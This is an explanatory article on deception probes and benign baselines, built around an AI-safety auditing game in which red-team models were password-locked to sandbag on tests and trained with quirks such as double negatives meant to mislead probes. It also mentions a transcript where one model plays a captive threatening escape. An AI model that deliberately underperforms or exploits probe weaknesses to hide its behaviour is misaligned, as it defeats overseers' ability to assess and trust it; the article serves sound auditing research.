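# How benign baselines are used to compare probe scores across AI models, and how they can cast false suspicion

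## What a probe score is, and why scores from two models are not directly comparable

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and returns a score for some property, such as deception. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less compute than monitors built from whole language models. Auditors can also examine probe scores when a model's written output looks innocent. In a typical audit, the investigator trains a deception probe for each of several models and runs the probes over transcripts of the models' behaviour to get one score per model. The investigator can't tell which scores are unusually high by comparing them directly, because scores from different models have no common zero. Auditors therefore also score each model on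 a set of harmless conversations, called the baseline, and measure how far its other scores rise above its baseline scores.

### From tokens to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called the activation. The length of the list and the number of layers vary between models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared models including Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers, and Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers and activations of 3,840 numbers. A probe's builder usually picks one layer, and the choice can affect the probe's accuracy. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes at every layer of six models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Probes on the early layers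 did little better than guessing, and accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way up the stack.

The builder also needs labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) start with about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false, and feed each one to the model twice, as though the model had written it. One copy comes after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other comes after a matching instruction to be deceptive. The statement is identical in both copies, so only the instruction can make the activations differ. They also discard the last five tokens of each statement to keep the probe from learning to detect false statements instead of deceptive intent. A sentence cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still end truly or falsely.

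The builder then standardises the activations, coordinate by coordinate, and fits a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The result is a formula that gives every token a score:

s = w·(h − μ)/σ + b

Here h is the activation for the token. The lists μ and σ have the same length as h and hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training examples, so (h − μ)/σ is how far each coordinate is from its training average, in standard deviations. The list w holds one weight per coordinate, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and b is a constant. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is close to 1 for tokens under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 for tokens under the honest one, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. For the training statements, a score of zero therefore means even odds between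 the two instructions, but it does not have that meaning for other kinds of text.

A reply contains many tokens, and its probe score is usually the average of their scores. Since the formula is linear, this equals the score of the reply's average activation. McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways of combining tokens, including the maximum and the last token alone, for spotting conversations where an error could do serious harm. Using only the last token consistently gave poor results. But for deceptive arguments, Boxo and colleagues scored only the final token because averaging lowered accuracy.

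A probe's performance depends more on the wording of its training instructions than on the layer or tokens used. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with varied settings, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. Two deception probes trained in nearly the same way can therefore behave rather differently, even on the same model.

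### Why the zero point is arbitrary

An auditor cannot simply train a probe on one model and apply it to another. The probe won't work if the two models' activations differ in length, and Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that even models of equal width can use different coordinate axes. In their test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, ordinary probes trained on one model performed at chance on the other. Researchers therefore fit a new probe for each model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did this for four open-weight models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, did it for 31, refitting even for fine-tuned versions of a model they had already probed.

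Each fitted probe has its own w, b, μ and σ, and so its own scale. Standardising corrects for differences between architectures in the raw size of activations, but not for differences in how good the probes are. Logistic regression gives more extreme scores where it can separate its two groups cleanly, so a score of 2 from a weak probe hardly means the same thing as a 2 from a strong one. Boxo and colleagues' probes had chance accuracy on models of 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% on models above 7 billion, and over 90% on larger models trained for reasoning.

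The larger problem is that μ and σ come only from the training data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice of computing both from the short training statements and applying the same numbers to every text scored afterwards. If h̄ is the average activation over a collection of texts, the average score on that collection is w·(h̄ − μ)/σ + b. On the training statements h̄ equals μ, so the average score is just b, which is near zero if half the examples are deceptive. On chat transcripts h̄ differs from μ because chat contains greetings, lists, code and several turns of talk, and on evaluation transcripts it differs again. Any part of that difference that lies along w shifts every score, honest or deceptive, and nothing in the training procedure keeps that shift at zero.

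To estimate the size of the shift, suppose there are 2,560 coordinates, each with a weight of size 0.01, and that chat text moves each coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation. If every movement has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 2,560 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 2.6. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.05. An auditor can't tell from the training data which case holds, and the answer may differ between two models.

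Two invented models show the consequence. Both have a median score of 0.5 on their evaluation transcripts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on benign conversations | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Range of the middle 90% of benign conversations | 0.1 to 0.8 | −1.6 to −0.8 |
| Median score on evaluation transcripts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise above the benign median | 0.1 | 1.7 |

A score of 0.5 is ordinary for Model A, where many harmless conversations exceed it, but far outside the probe's normal range for Model B. An auditor who sorted models by raw score would rank the two equally. If Model A's evaluation median were 0.7 instead, the auditor would rank A as more suspicious than B.

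### Measuring from a benign baseline

The last row of the table shows the usual remedy. A model's elevation is its median score on the target text, meaning the transcripts under investigation, minus its median score on the baseline. Both medians must come from the same model and the same probe. The median works better than the mean here because a few odd conversations barely change it. Natarajan and colleagues report "control-adjusted" scores, which subtract each probe's median on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and replies. Their probes all read a single model, but they still need the adjustment because each probe has its own w. Taylor and colleagues used a baseline to compare different models in an audit for sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true capabilities in an evaluation. In that audit, a small baseline made one benign model look deceptive.

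Baseline conversations are usually off-policy, which means the model did not write them. The auditor inserts a ready-made reply where the model's own would go and records the activations as the model reads it. The training statements about blue whales are also off-policy. The target text in an audit is normally on-policy, which means the model generated it, because the auditor wants to know how the model itself behaves.

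Borrowed text has two advantages for a baseline. First, every model reads the same words, so a difference between two baselines cannot come from one model writing more or using more bullet points than the other. Second, the auditor does not have to trust the model to write benign text. If an untrusted model wrote its own baseline and was already deceptive in ordinary chat, the deception would raise the baseline and shrink the elevation. Taylor and colleagues had a similar problem when they chose training data for a probe to detect sandbagging. Their auditors could not be sure that a suspect model was performing honestly on any task, so they could not safely label any of its output benign. They used transcripts from a smaller model that they trusted.

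Elevation compares text the model wrote with text it only read, so some of the gap may reflect authorship alone. It is also subject to sampling error in the baseline median, which can be considerable when the baseline has only a handful of conversations.

### Ranking, thresholds and comparisons between models

An auditor can use a probe to rank texts from one model, to flag individual texts, or to compare models. Published results mostly concern ranking and flagging, and good results on those tasks are weak evidence that comparisons between models are valid.

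AUROC is the standard measure of how well a probe ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case, say a lie, scores above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the cases backwards, as the default probe of Natarajan and colleagues did on one set of lies told under pressure, where its AUROC was 0.374. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 3 to every score from one model would not change its AUROC, but might move that model to the top of a list sorted by raw score. Goyal and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well their probes separate lies from honest replies, so their results do not show where the zero point is on any model's scale.

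Even a probe that transfers to a new model with an excellent AUROC can score every text from that model two points too high. Bakker and Louizos avoid the mismatch of coordinates by describing each text by its angular distances to a fixed set of example texts that every model reads. Their transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that a probe achieves on its own model. Alpman and Altun instead use 600 unlabelled sentences to rotate one model's activations onto another's, and retain 94 to 99.5% on properties of the input text. On sycophancy, where the label depends on what the model itself does, their transferred logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Both methods help anyone who lacks labelled data for a new model. Before fitting the rotation, Alpman and Altun also subtract each model's average activation on the shared sentences, which is in effect a baseline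 applied before the scores are computed.

Flagging individual texts requires a threshold, the score above which the auditor treats a text as suspicious. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that the threshold flags, and the true positive rate is the share of real cases that it catches. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flags 1% of Alpaca replies. On models that they had fine-tuned to hide something, one established type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, down from 0.91 on models that they had merely prompted to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest replies passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The scores still ranked lies above honest replies fairly well, but the threshold barely separated the two, as happens when nearly all the scores fall on one side of it.

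Cooney and colleagues also re-examined the 2025 work that introduced this type of probe, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive cases at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

Comparisons between models are harder to check than ranking or flagging, which can be tested against labelled examples from the model in question. An auditor comparing suspect models has no labels for them, because whether a given model is deceptive is still in dispute. The auditor therefore has to rely on the baseline to make the scores comparable. Some auditors also shift one model's scores until its baseline median matches that of a model they trust.

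Researchers call this procedure calibration, but the word has another meaning in statistics. There, a classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities are accurate, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out positive. McKenzie and colleagues use the statistical sense when they mention "imperfect probe calibration". In comparisons between models, calibration means fixing a reference level from which to measure, which doesn't establish whether the probe's probabilities are accurate. An elevation of 1.7 therefore doesn't mean that deception is 1.7 times as likely, and it isn't a probability. McKenzie and colleagues also took a reference level from observed scores instead of the probe's nominal scale. They did not trust a probability of 0.5 to mark the true midpoint, so they identified uncertain cases by their distance from the median score in the data.

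## The case: a benign model that looked deceptive against a small baseline

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran its sandbagging audit as a game, with collaborators at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five language models, some of which hid their abilities in tests, and a blue team had to work out which ones. The blue team's tools included deception probes, whose scores it measured relative to a small benign baseline. Maple, a benign model, scored above that baseline, which made the team more suspicious of it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared Maple's scores with a larger and more varied baseline, and the scores were no longer elevated.

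### Five models and one trusted reference

The red team chose the tests as well as the models. BIG-Bench Hard consists of reasoning puzzles, GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and BigCodeBench consists of programming tasks that require working code. The other two tests require a model to use software tools over many steps. In Intercode CTF, the model searches a computer system for a hidden string of text, and in the last test it plays tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

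The red team fine-tuned the two sandbaggers to perform below their ability unless the input contained a trigger, called a password. The organisers could use the password to unlock a model and confirm its hidden ability. The blue team never had the passwords. The red team could also train any of the models to show distractor behaviours, which were harmless but meant to cause false alarms. It could not train a model directly against a probe, but it could choose behaviours that it expected to produce misleading probe scores.

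The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. For each model it stated a credence, its probability that the model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign a credence of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and back each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

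| Model | Type | Peculiarity | Credence, phase one | Credence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | Benign | Occasionally reasons in Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | Overuses double negatives; repeats answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | Copy of the reference model, padded with idle layers | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | None added | 25% | 96% |
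| Oak | Sandbags on Intercode CTF only | Same habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |

The team classified one model of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

The rules also limited the team's comparisons. The team was allowed to compare one model's results across tests, and to compare any model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that it knew to be benign. It was not allowed to compare the untrusted models with one another, because the organisers wanted to imitate an audit of a single unknown model. It was also not allowed to try to work out which public model the red team had started from.

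These restrictions made the baseline matter more. If the team had been allowed to compare the probe results of all five models, it could have seen whether a rise above the baseline was unusual. Instead, it could compare Maple only with the reference model, which was much smaller and came from a different developer.

### How the team trained and checked its probes

The blue team used nearly the same training recipe as Natarajan and colleagues did later, including dropping the last five tokens of each true or false statement. The team followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and, based on their findings, set the strength of the penalty on large weights to 10.

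The team used two probes on each model, one on a middle layer and one on the final layer. The middle layer was layer 32 in most models, layer 22 in the reference model and layer 132 in the padded Yew. The team had no time to test every layer. It relied mostly on the final-layer probes because it feared that the red team had fine-tuned only the last few layers, in which case the middle-layer probes would have detected nothing.

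To check the probes, the team tested them on statements held back from training. It also prompted each model to sandbag and looked at whether the deception score rose as accuracy fell. Finally, it wrote 53 validation chats with help from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In 33 of these the assistant was plainly deceptive, with or without an instruction to deceive. Thirteen were ambiguous, and only seven were plainly benign.

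All three checks concern how one probe behaves on one model, so a probe can pass them and still have a different zero point from every other probe. If the seven benign chats had also scored above the baseline on Maple, the team would have had a warning that the baseline was unusually low. The paper doesn't mention this comparison.

### The small baseline

Taylor and colleagues describe the baseline as a small set of benign off-policy conversations but do not state how many it contains. They print five examples. In the first, the user says hello and asks how the assistant is. In the others, the user asks for the capital of France, an explanation of photosynthesis, a Python function that calculates factorials, and the benefits of exercise. Each conversation starts with the same instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by one question and one reply.

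The five replies are very short. Four are prose of 6 to 19 words, and the fifth is a line of introduction followed by a few lines of code. The score for the sentence about Paris is an average over fewer than a dozen activations.

Maple's evaluation transcripts were quite different from the baseline replies. They contained worked reasoning on science questions, whole pieces of code and, in tic-tac-toe, repeated calls to the game's tools. Maple had also written them itself, whereas it only read the baseline replies. Its habit of switching into foreign languages could hardly have moved a median by itself, because about 95% of its transcripts were entirely in English. But the training that produced the habit may have shifted Maple's activations on English text too.

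### Maple against two baselines

Maple's final-layer scores were higher on the evaluations than on the small baseline. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues replaced the small baseline with Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies.

The paper's text gives no figure for Maple's original elevation. The published charts of calibrated scores use Alpaca as the baseline, so they show the scores after the change. Taylor and colleagues report that deception scores in these charts were generally not elevated on the benign models. Without the original figure, we can't tell whether Maple's score fell from very high to ordinary or from slightly high to slightly less high.

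Maple's elevation is T − B, where T is its median score on the evaluations and B is its median score on the baseline. Maple, its probe and its evaluation transcripts did not change between the two analyses, so T was the same in both. If the elevation vanished, B must have risen by about the amount of the original elevation. This means Maple's probe scored ordinary Alpaca chat about as high as the evaluations, and scored the small set of very simple chats lower than both. The team had mistaken those low baseline scores for high scores on the evaluations.

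It is harder to say why the small set scored low, because Alpaca differs from it in several ways. Alpaca is larger, which makes its median steadier. It is also more varied, and its instructions and replies differ from the printed chats in length and format. Any one of these differences could explain the result. One way to test the effect of sample size would be to draw five Alpaca chats at random, many times over, and recompute Maple's elevation each time. If the elevation were often as high as it was in the game, sample size alone would be enough to explain the result. If it almost never were, the content or form of the hand-written chats would be a more likely explanation. Taylor and colleagues report no such test.

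The comparison also gives no information about on-policy baselines. Alpaca comes with ready-made replies, and Taylor and colleagues do not mention replacing them with Maple's own. If they used the dataset as it stands, both baselines consisted of text that Maple didn't write. Maple did not look deceptive against one of them, so using such text doesn't necessarily produce a false alarm here, but a baseline of Maple's own replies might have given a different result.

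The red team built Maple from Mistral-Large, and Mistral's chat templates are another possible source of error. A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the string of tokens a model reads. Taylor and Bloom, who co-wrote the paper, complain in an informal commentary about Mistral's templates, which by default move system and tool messages to after the user's last message and omit them if the conversation ends with an assistant reply. A researcher who feeds in a finished transcript can therefore record activations for a different input from the one the model originally received. Taylor and Bloom don't connect this with Maple's score, and it may not have affected it. But such an error could shift the scores of evaluation transcripts and baseline chats by different amounts, and adding more baseline chats would not necessarily reveal it.

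The researchers also knew by then that Maple was benign. Someone who knows the right answer can try baselines until one produces that answer, and Taylor and colleagues warn that success after unblinding is weak evidence about what a blinded team could have done. This is less worrying here because Alpaca is a conventional baseline, which Natarajan and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues also used. The researchers applied it to all the models, including Cedar, the sandbagger, whose scores remained high. A baseline chosen only to make elevations disappear would presumably have removed Cedar's too.

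Taylor and colleagues concede that Maple may not be benign. In one of its 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, it played a captive named "Stein" who threatened to break out of a virtual dungeon and hunt down his captor. The red team had not known about this. It makes little difference to the baseline, because one transcript in 3,200 can hardly move a median and nothing suggests that Maple was underperforming on purpose.

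### How much the baseline added to the verdict

The team was 91% confident that Maple was sandbagging, largely because of other evidence. Taylor and colleagues attribute most of the phase-one predictions to prompting. The team added instructions or worked examples to a test and looked for suspicious jumps in accuracy. Maple normally won or drew only 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, but its success rate rose to 48% when the team showed it a transcript of a successful game. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging.

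The innocent explanation was that a model could succeed by copying the example. The example showed Maple how to call the game's tools correctly, and the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way. The Mistral model behind Maple was just as poor at the game, succeeding 4% of the time, but the rules kept the blue team from looking for that model. The team did see the small reference model succeed 97% of the time, which made Maple's 5% success rate look deliberate.

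The credences for individual tests fit this account. The team gave Maple 90% on tic-tac-toe, 67% on GPQA Diamond, 40% on BigCodeBench and 20% on BIG-Bench Hard. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its overall credences, because the rules required at least 90% for a successful accusation. The team gave all four models it accused between 91% and 95%.

So the small baseline added to a suspicion that the team already thought it had good reason to hold. Taylor and colleagues say that Maple's elevated probe scores made the team more suspicious, but they don't estimate by how much. There was only one blue team, so nobody can check what it would have decided without the probe result.

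The trusted reference model was a poor guide more generally. Benign models responded to different prompts in different ways, and Taylor and colleagues call calibration against the reference model "ineffective and misleading" for judging those responses. Yew is an extreme example. The red team made it by inserting 300 layers into the reference model that pass their input along unchanged, so its calculations are mathematically equivalent to the reference model's. The blue team expected better performance from a model with 73 billion parameters and gave Yew 95%, its highest credence in the first phase.

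The team cleared Maple because of how it responded to training, not because of a better baseline. In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test, expecting a sandbagger to improve much more than an honest model. It ran out of time before it could train Yew. Maple's accuracy rose from 49% to 54% on GPQA Diamond and stayed at 91% on BIG-Bench Hard. The team lowered its credence that Maple was sandbagging to 49%, just under the limit for a benign model. The Alpaca comparison came after the game was over.

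### Cedar, whose high scores the team disregarded

The team counted a doubtful elevation against Maple but set aside a much better supported one in Cedar. Cedar's scores were high on many of the tests, at both the middle and the final layer, whether taken as raw numbers, relative to the chat baseline or relative to the reference model. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. For Maple, Taylor and colleagues mention an elevation only at the final layer and only relative to the small baseline.

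Agreement among the three comparisons is stronger evidence than any one of them. A high raw score may only mean that the probe's zero point is off. Subtracting the baseline corrects for that, but any model might still score higher on difficult tests than on small talk. The comparison with the reference model addresses this possibility, to the extent that the reference model reacts to the tests as a larger model would.

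After the game, the researchers had the password, so they could run a cleaner test. Cedar's scores were significantly higher when it was sandbagging than when the password unlocked it. This comparison uses the same model, probe and tests, so it doesn't need a baseline to put two models' scores on a common scale. Cedar also scored significantly higher than the original model behind it, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for whether Cedar had answered each question correctly. This adjustment matters because a probe that merely reacted to wrong answers would also give high scores to a model that gets many questions wrong.

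In tic-tac-toe, however, Cedar's deception scores tended to be higher in games it played correctly than in games where it blundered because of its sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues call this confusing and do not explain it. The result suggests that the probe was better at identifying Cedar as a suspicious model than at identifying which of its answers were dishonest.

The blue team gave Cedar a credence of 25% and called it "the only model that should be deployed". Its transcripts looked innocent and prompting hardly changed its accuracy, so the probe results were almost the only evidence against it. The team could not be sure that the probes had learned to detect deception rather than something else. Taylor and colleagues think that a closer look at which tokens set off the probes might have increased the team's confidence, but doubt it could have produced indisputable evidence.

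If the team had trusted its probes during the game, it would have wrongly flagged Maple, a benign model, along with Cedar, the sandbagger. Both had elevated scores, and the team had no way of knowing that Maple's elevation was an artefact. A sounder baseline would have helped by removing Maple's elevation while leaving Cedar's in place, as happened when the researchers switched to Alpaca.

### Baobab and Oak: false alarms that come from the text

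Baobab's false alarms had another cause. The red team had seen deception probes respond to double negatives and repeated answer options in earlier models, so it trained both habits into Baobab. In one answer to a physics question, Baobab goes through all four options and remarks that there is "not going to be no double-negative errors". The probe gave many falsely high scores to passages like this.

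When the blue team looked at the scores token by token, it saw that the high values fell on the odd phrases. But it had no method for removing the effect of those phrases to check whether there was also any real sign of deception. Leaving those tokens out of the scoring might not be enough, because the activations for later tokens depend on earlier ones, so their scores could still carry some of the effect.

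A larger set of ordinary chats may not fix this. Maple's reference level was too low, which better baseline chats could correct. But Baobab repeats the answer options when given a multiple-choice question, and ordinary chats contain few such questions, so subtracting the chat median leaves most of this habit's effect in the evaluation score. To cancel that effect, the baseline would have to include multiple-choice questions that Baobab itself had answered, and the auditor would have to be sure those answers were honest.

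The probe was not the only reason for the team's 92% credence on Baobab, as was also true for Maple. The team was most suspicious of Baobab's results on GPQA Diamond (90% credence) and tic-tac-toe (80%). On GPQA Diamond, an automated tool for reading transcripts had reported strong evidence of sandbagging, including nonsensical arithmetic and an accuracy suspiciously close to 50%. In the second phase, training on one correct answer raised Baobab's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 10 percentage points, but the team did not change its mind.

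Oak had the same habits as Baobab but really was sandbagging, on Intercode CTF. Its final-layer probe responded to tokens in a pattern that nobody could interpret. The deception score did not rise when the team prompted Oak to sandbag, so they disregarded the probe. A later comparison using the password showed they were right, since Oak's deception scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was unlocked. Taylor and Bloom write that they remain confused about this. They would have expected the double negatives to drown out the signal on Oak, but the probes seemed to fail altogether.

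After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried a second type of probe, trained on transcripts in which the reference model had been told to sandbag. Once they centred the scores on the control data, Oak's probe scores were consistently lower than the benign reference model's, even on the validation data, so an auditor who trusted them would have judged Oak the more honest model even though it was sandbagging. Cedar's probe scores were higher than the reference model's on Intercode CTF and tic-tac-toe but not on BIG-Bench Hard, where Cedar was also sandbagging, and changing the baseline can't fix a probe that doesn't respond to the behaviour it is meant to detect.

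### A feature that rose only after alignment

The researchers ran into the baseline problem again when they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many of these features have a meaning that people can recognise. The company Goodfire had published a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the red team had used to make both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues applied it to Cedar, Oak and the original model, using 100 Alpaca samples as the benign baseline.

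One feature that looked relevant was automatically labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". It appeared more active on the sandbaggers during evaluations than on the original model. On Cedar, it was also more active than when the password unlocked the model. But both sandbaggers showed the rise only after the researchers applied median alignment, which shifts each model's values so that the medians on Alpaca match.

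The feature was 1.01 units weaker than usual in Cedar's Alpaca chats. Alignment adds that considerable amount to all of Cedar's values, including those from the evaluations. Cedar would therefore score 1.01 units higher, and look more suspicious, than a model with a typical Alpaca baseline and identical activity on the evaluations.

The shift is justified if fine-tuning lowered the feature by the same amount on every kind of text. In that case, alignment restores a fair comparison, and the remaining rise comes from the evaluations. If fine-tuning lowered the feature only in chat, alignment creates the rise. The case for aligning is also weaker here than it is for probes. Probes need a common reference level because each model has its own probe with its own zero. Here the researchers used a single autoencoder for all three models, so the values were already on one scale.

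On Oak, the feature's activity did not differ significantly between the sandbagging version and the version unlocked with the password, so its increase over the original model probably came from fine-tuning in general rather than from sandbagging. On Cedar, its activity did differ between the two versions, but it corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar underperformed on each test. It was also not among Cedar's most active features, so a blinded team checking the top of the list would have missed it.

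A benign model could have fallen under suspicion in the same way. On the evaluations, the original Llama model's most active feature was labelled as explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model did not explicitly refuse anything. On Alpaca, this feature was not in the top 20. An auditor comparing the evaluations with benign chat would have seen a refusal-related feature rise sharply in a model that nobody had trained to sandbag.

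### The difficulty of choosing benign conversations

Taylor and colleagues describe choosing a control distribution, their term for the baseline, as a trade-off. The auditor needs conversations in which the model is certainly not sandbagging, but they should also be as similar as possible to the evaluations, so that a difference in scores does not merely reflect a difference in the kind of text. A model asked for the capital of France is almost certainly not sandbagging, but the question has little in common with searching a computer for a hidden string. Difficult science questions would be closer to the evaluations, but an untrusted model may well be sandbagging on them.

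If the first requirement isn't met, the baseline is too high and the auditor may miss a sandbagger, which is the opposite of the error made with Maple. Taylor and colleagues point out that an adversarial model might exploit this.

The feature results give some reason to take the danger seriously. On the harmless Alpaca chats, a feature labeled as explaining a programming error was among Cedar's ten most active in all 100 samples, and a feature for rejecting the user's request was in Oak's top ten in 60. Neither feature was on the original model's list of most frequent features. Cedar received no password in ordinary chat, so it may have been in its sandbagging state then too. An auditor who routinely subtracts the Alpaca level discards this information. Even so, Cedar's deception scores stayed above the reference model's after median alignment on Alpaca, so any contamination of the baseline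 was too small to hide the difference.

In their commentary, Taylor and Bloom call calibration against control distributions "tricky". AISI's public summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), reports mixed success across ten detection methods. AISI considers linear probes useful for identifying sandbagging but "fragile and easily confused", and says this leads to false negatives, although the error on Maple was a false positive. Taylor and colleagues call for probing methods that are more robust to both kinds of error, but they give no rule for how many benign conversations an auditor needs or what those conversations should contain.

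## What subtracting a baseline removes, and what it leaves in

Subtracting a baseline removes any constant that a probe adds to all of one model's scores, but not the effect of the text itself. If a probe scores computer code higher than small talk, an honest model will show an elevation on a coding test. Auditors try to allow for this by also measuring a trusted reference model's elevation, which works only if the change of text affects both models' scores similarly. A baseline median from a few chats also has a sampling error, which can be large enough to cause a false alarm.

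### Median alignment

In their charts, Taylor and colleagues plotted each model's probe scores beside those of the trusted reference model. They first shifted each model's scores so that its median on the baseline matched the reference model's. This is median alignment. It replaces each score s with

s′ = s − med_B(model) + med_B(reference)

where med_B is a model's median score on the baseline. Here is an example with invented numbers:

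| | Suspect model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Median on the baseline, B | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Median on the evaluations, T | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Elevation, T − B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Evaluation median after alignment | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Before alignment, the suspect's evaluation median is 1.9 above the reference's. Alignment lowers all the suspect's scores by 1.7, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Subtracting one elevation from the other gives the same 0.2. This is true in general, because the gap between two aligned evaluation medians equals

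(T − B) for the model − (T − B) for the reference

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. To estimate the effect of a new law, they compare the change in a region that adopted it with the change over the same period in a region that did not. They have to assume that the two regions would have changed equally without the law. The auditor similarly assumes that a benign model's scores would change from the baseline to the evaluations by as much as the reference model's do.

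Subtracting the baseline cancels any constant offset, because the offset raises T and B equally, but it doesn't cancel a difference in scale. If the suspect's probe gave scores twice as large, its elevation would be 1.2 instead of 0.6, and the gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.8. A better probe tends to give more extreme scores, so a benign model can look suspicious just because its probe is better than the reference's. Dividing each model's scores by the spread of its baseline scores would help if that spread reflected the probe's scale. But the scores from a handful of similar chats may have a very small spread, and dividing by it would exaggerate every elevation.

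### When benign models move by different amounts

It helps to split each median into parts. Let a be the model's constant offset, c the effect of the kind of text on an honest model, and h the effect of any deception. Then, roughly,

B = a + c_B + h_B

T = a + c_T + h_T

T − B = (c_T − c_B) + (h_T − h_B)

The first bracket in the last line is the benign shift, which is how much an honest model's score would change between the two kinds of text. Alignment subtracts the reference model's benign shift from the suspect's elevation. The remainder measures deception on the evaluations only if both models have the same benign shift and the suspect is not deceptive on the baseline.

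Benign shifts are most likely to match when the reference is nearly identical to the model being tested. Yew, the padded copy of the reference model, is the ideal case, because a final-layer probe trained in the same way should give both models the same score on the same text. Cedar's original model would have been a good reference for Cedar, but under the rules, the blue team could not make that comparison.

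Maple and Baobab were less like the reference because the red team built them from another developer's models. Each developer trains on its own mixture of chat, code and tool use, so a tool call may change one model's score by moving its activations along its probe's direction, but barely affect another model's score. The probes' training statements contain no tool calls, so their training does nothing to prevent this.

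Size matters partly because models of different ability write different evaluation transcripts. In tic-tac-toe, the reference model nearly always succeeded and Maple nearly always failed, so comparing their transcripts largely means comparing successes with failures. If failed tool calls raise the probe score, Maple will have the larger elevation even if it isn't being deceptive. Style can have the same effect, because a model that restates each question and hedges its answers produces different tokens for the probe to score than a model that answers in one line.

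The auditor can partly separate these causes by having the reference model read the suspect's transcripts. If the reference's scores rise as much as the suspect's do, the text probably explains the rise. If only the suspect's scores rise, the cause may be deception or another difference between the two models. The test isn't conclusive, because reading another model's text may itself shift the reference's activations.

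A single reference also doesn't show how much benign models vary. If ten trusted models had benign shifts between 0.1 and 1.0, a suspect's shift of 0.9 would be unremarkable, but an auditor whose only reference had shifted by 0.2 would see a large excess.

### The wrong chats and too few chats

A poorly chosen baseline can create an elevation even before the model is compared with a reference model. Suppose a benign model scores −1.0, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and 0.2 on five toy chats, giving a baseline median of −0.6. If its median on the evaluations is 0.3, its elevation is 0.9. On a broader baseline that includes long answers, code and worked reasoning, the same model has a median of 0.2, so its elevation is 0.1.

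More toy chats wouldn't help. If such chats have a median of −0.6 in general, then 5,000 of them would give a very precise estimate of −0.6, and the elevation would still be 0.9. This error is bias, because the auditor is estimating the wrong quantity, and the remedy is to include other kinds of text. Sampling error occurs when the chats are the right kind but there are too few of them, so collecting more would help. Either problem could have caused Maple's false alarm.

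The size of the sampling error depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose that the scores of suitable benign chats follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The standard error of a median is its typical distance from the true value. For n chats it is about

√(π/2) × σ/√n ≈ 1.25σ/√n

The mean would have a standard error of σ/√n, so the median is less precise, but odd values affect it less. With 100 chats, the formula for the median gives a standard error of 0.125σ. The formula's result is slightly too high for very small samples, and the exact figure for five chats is about 0.54σ. Halving the error takes about four times as many chats.

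Now suppose that the auditor flags any model with an elevation above 0.5σ. Take a benign model whose true elevation is zero, and assume that the auditor has enough transcripts to know the target median exactly. A false alarm then occurs whenever the baseline median comes out more than 0.5σ too low. With five chats, this happens if at least three of them score that low. Each has a probability of 0.309 of doing so, and the chance of three or more is

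10(0.309)³(0.691)² + 5(0.309)⁴(0.691) + (0.309)⁵ ≈ 0.175

The auditor would therefore flag this benign model about 17.5% of the time. With 17 chats the rate falls to 4.8%, and with 100 it is below 0.01%.

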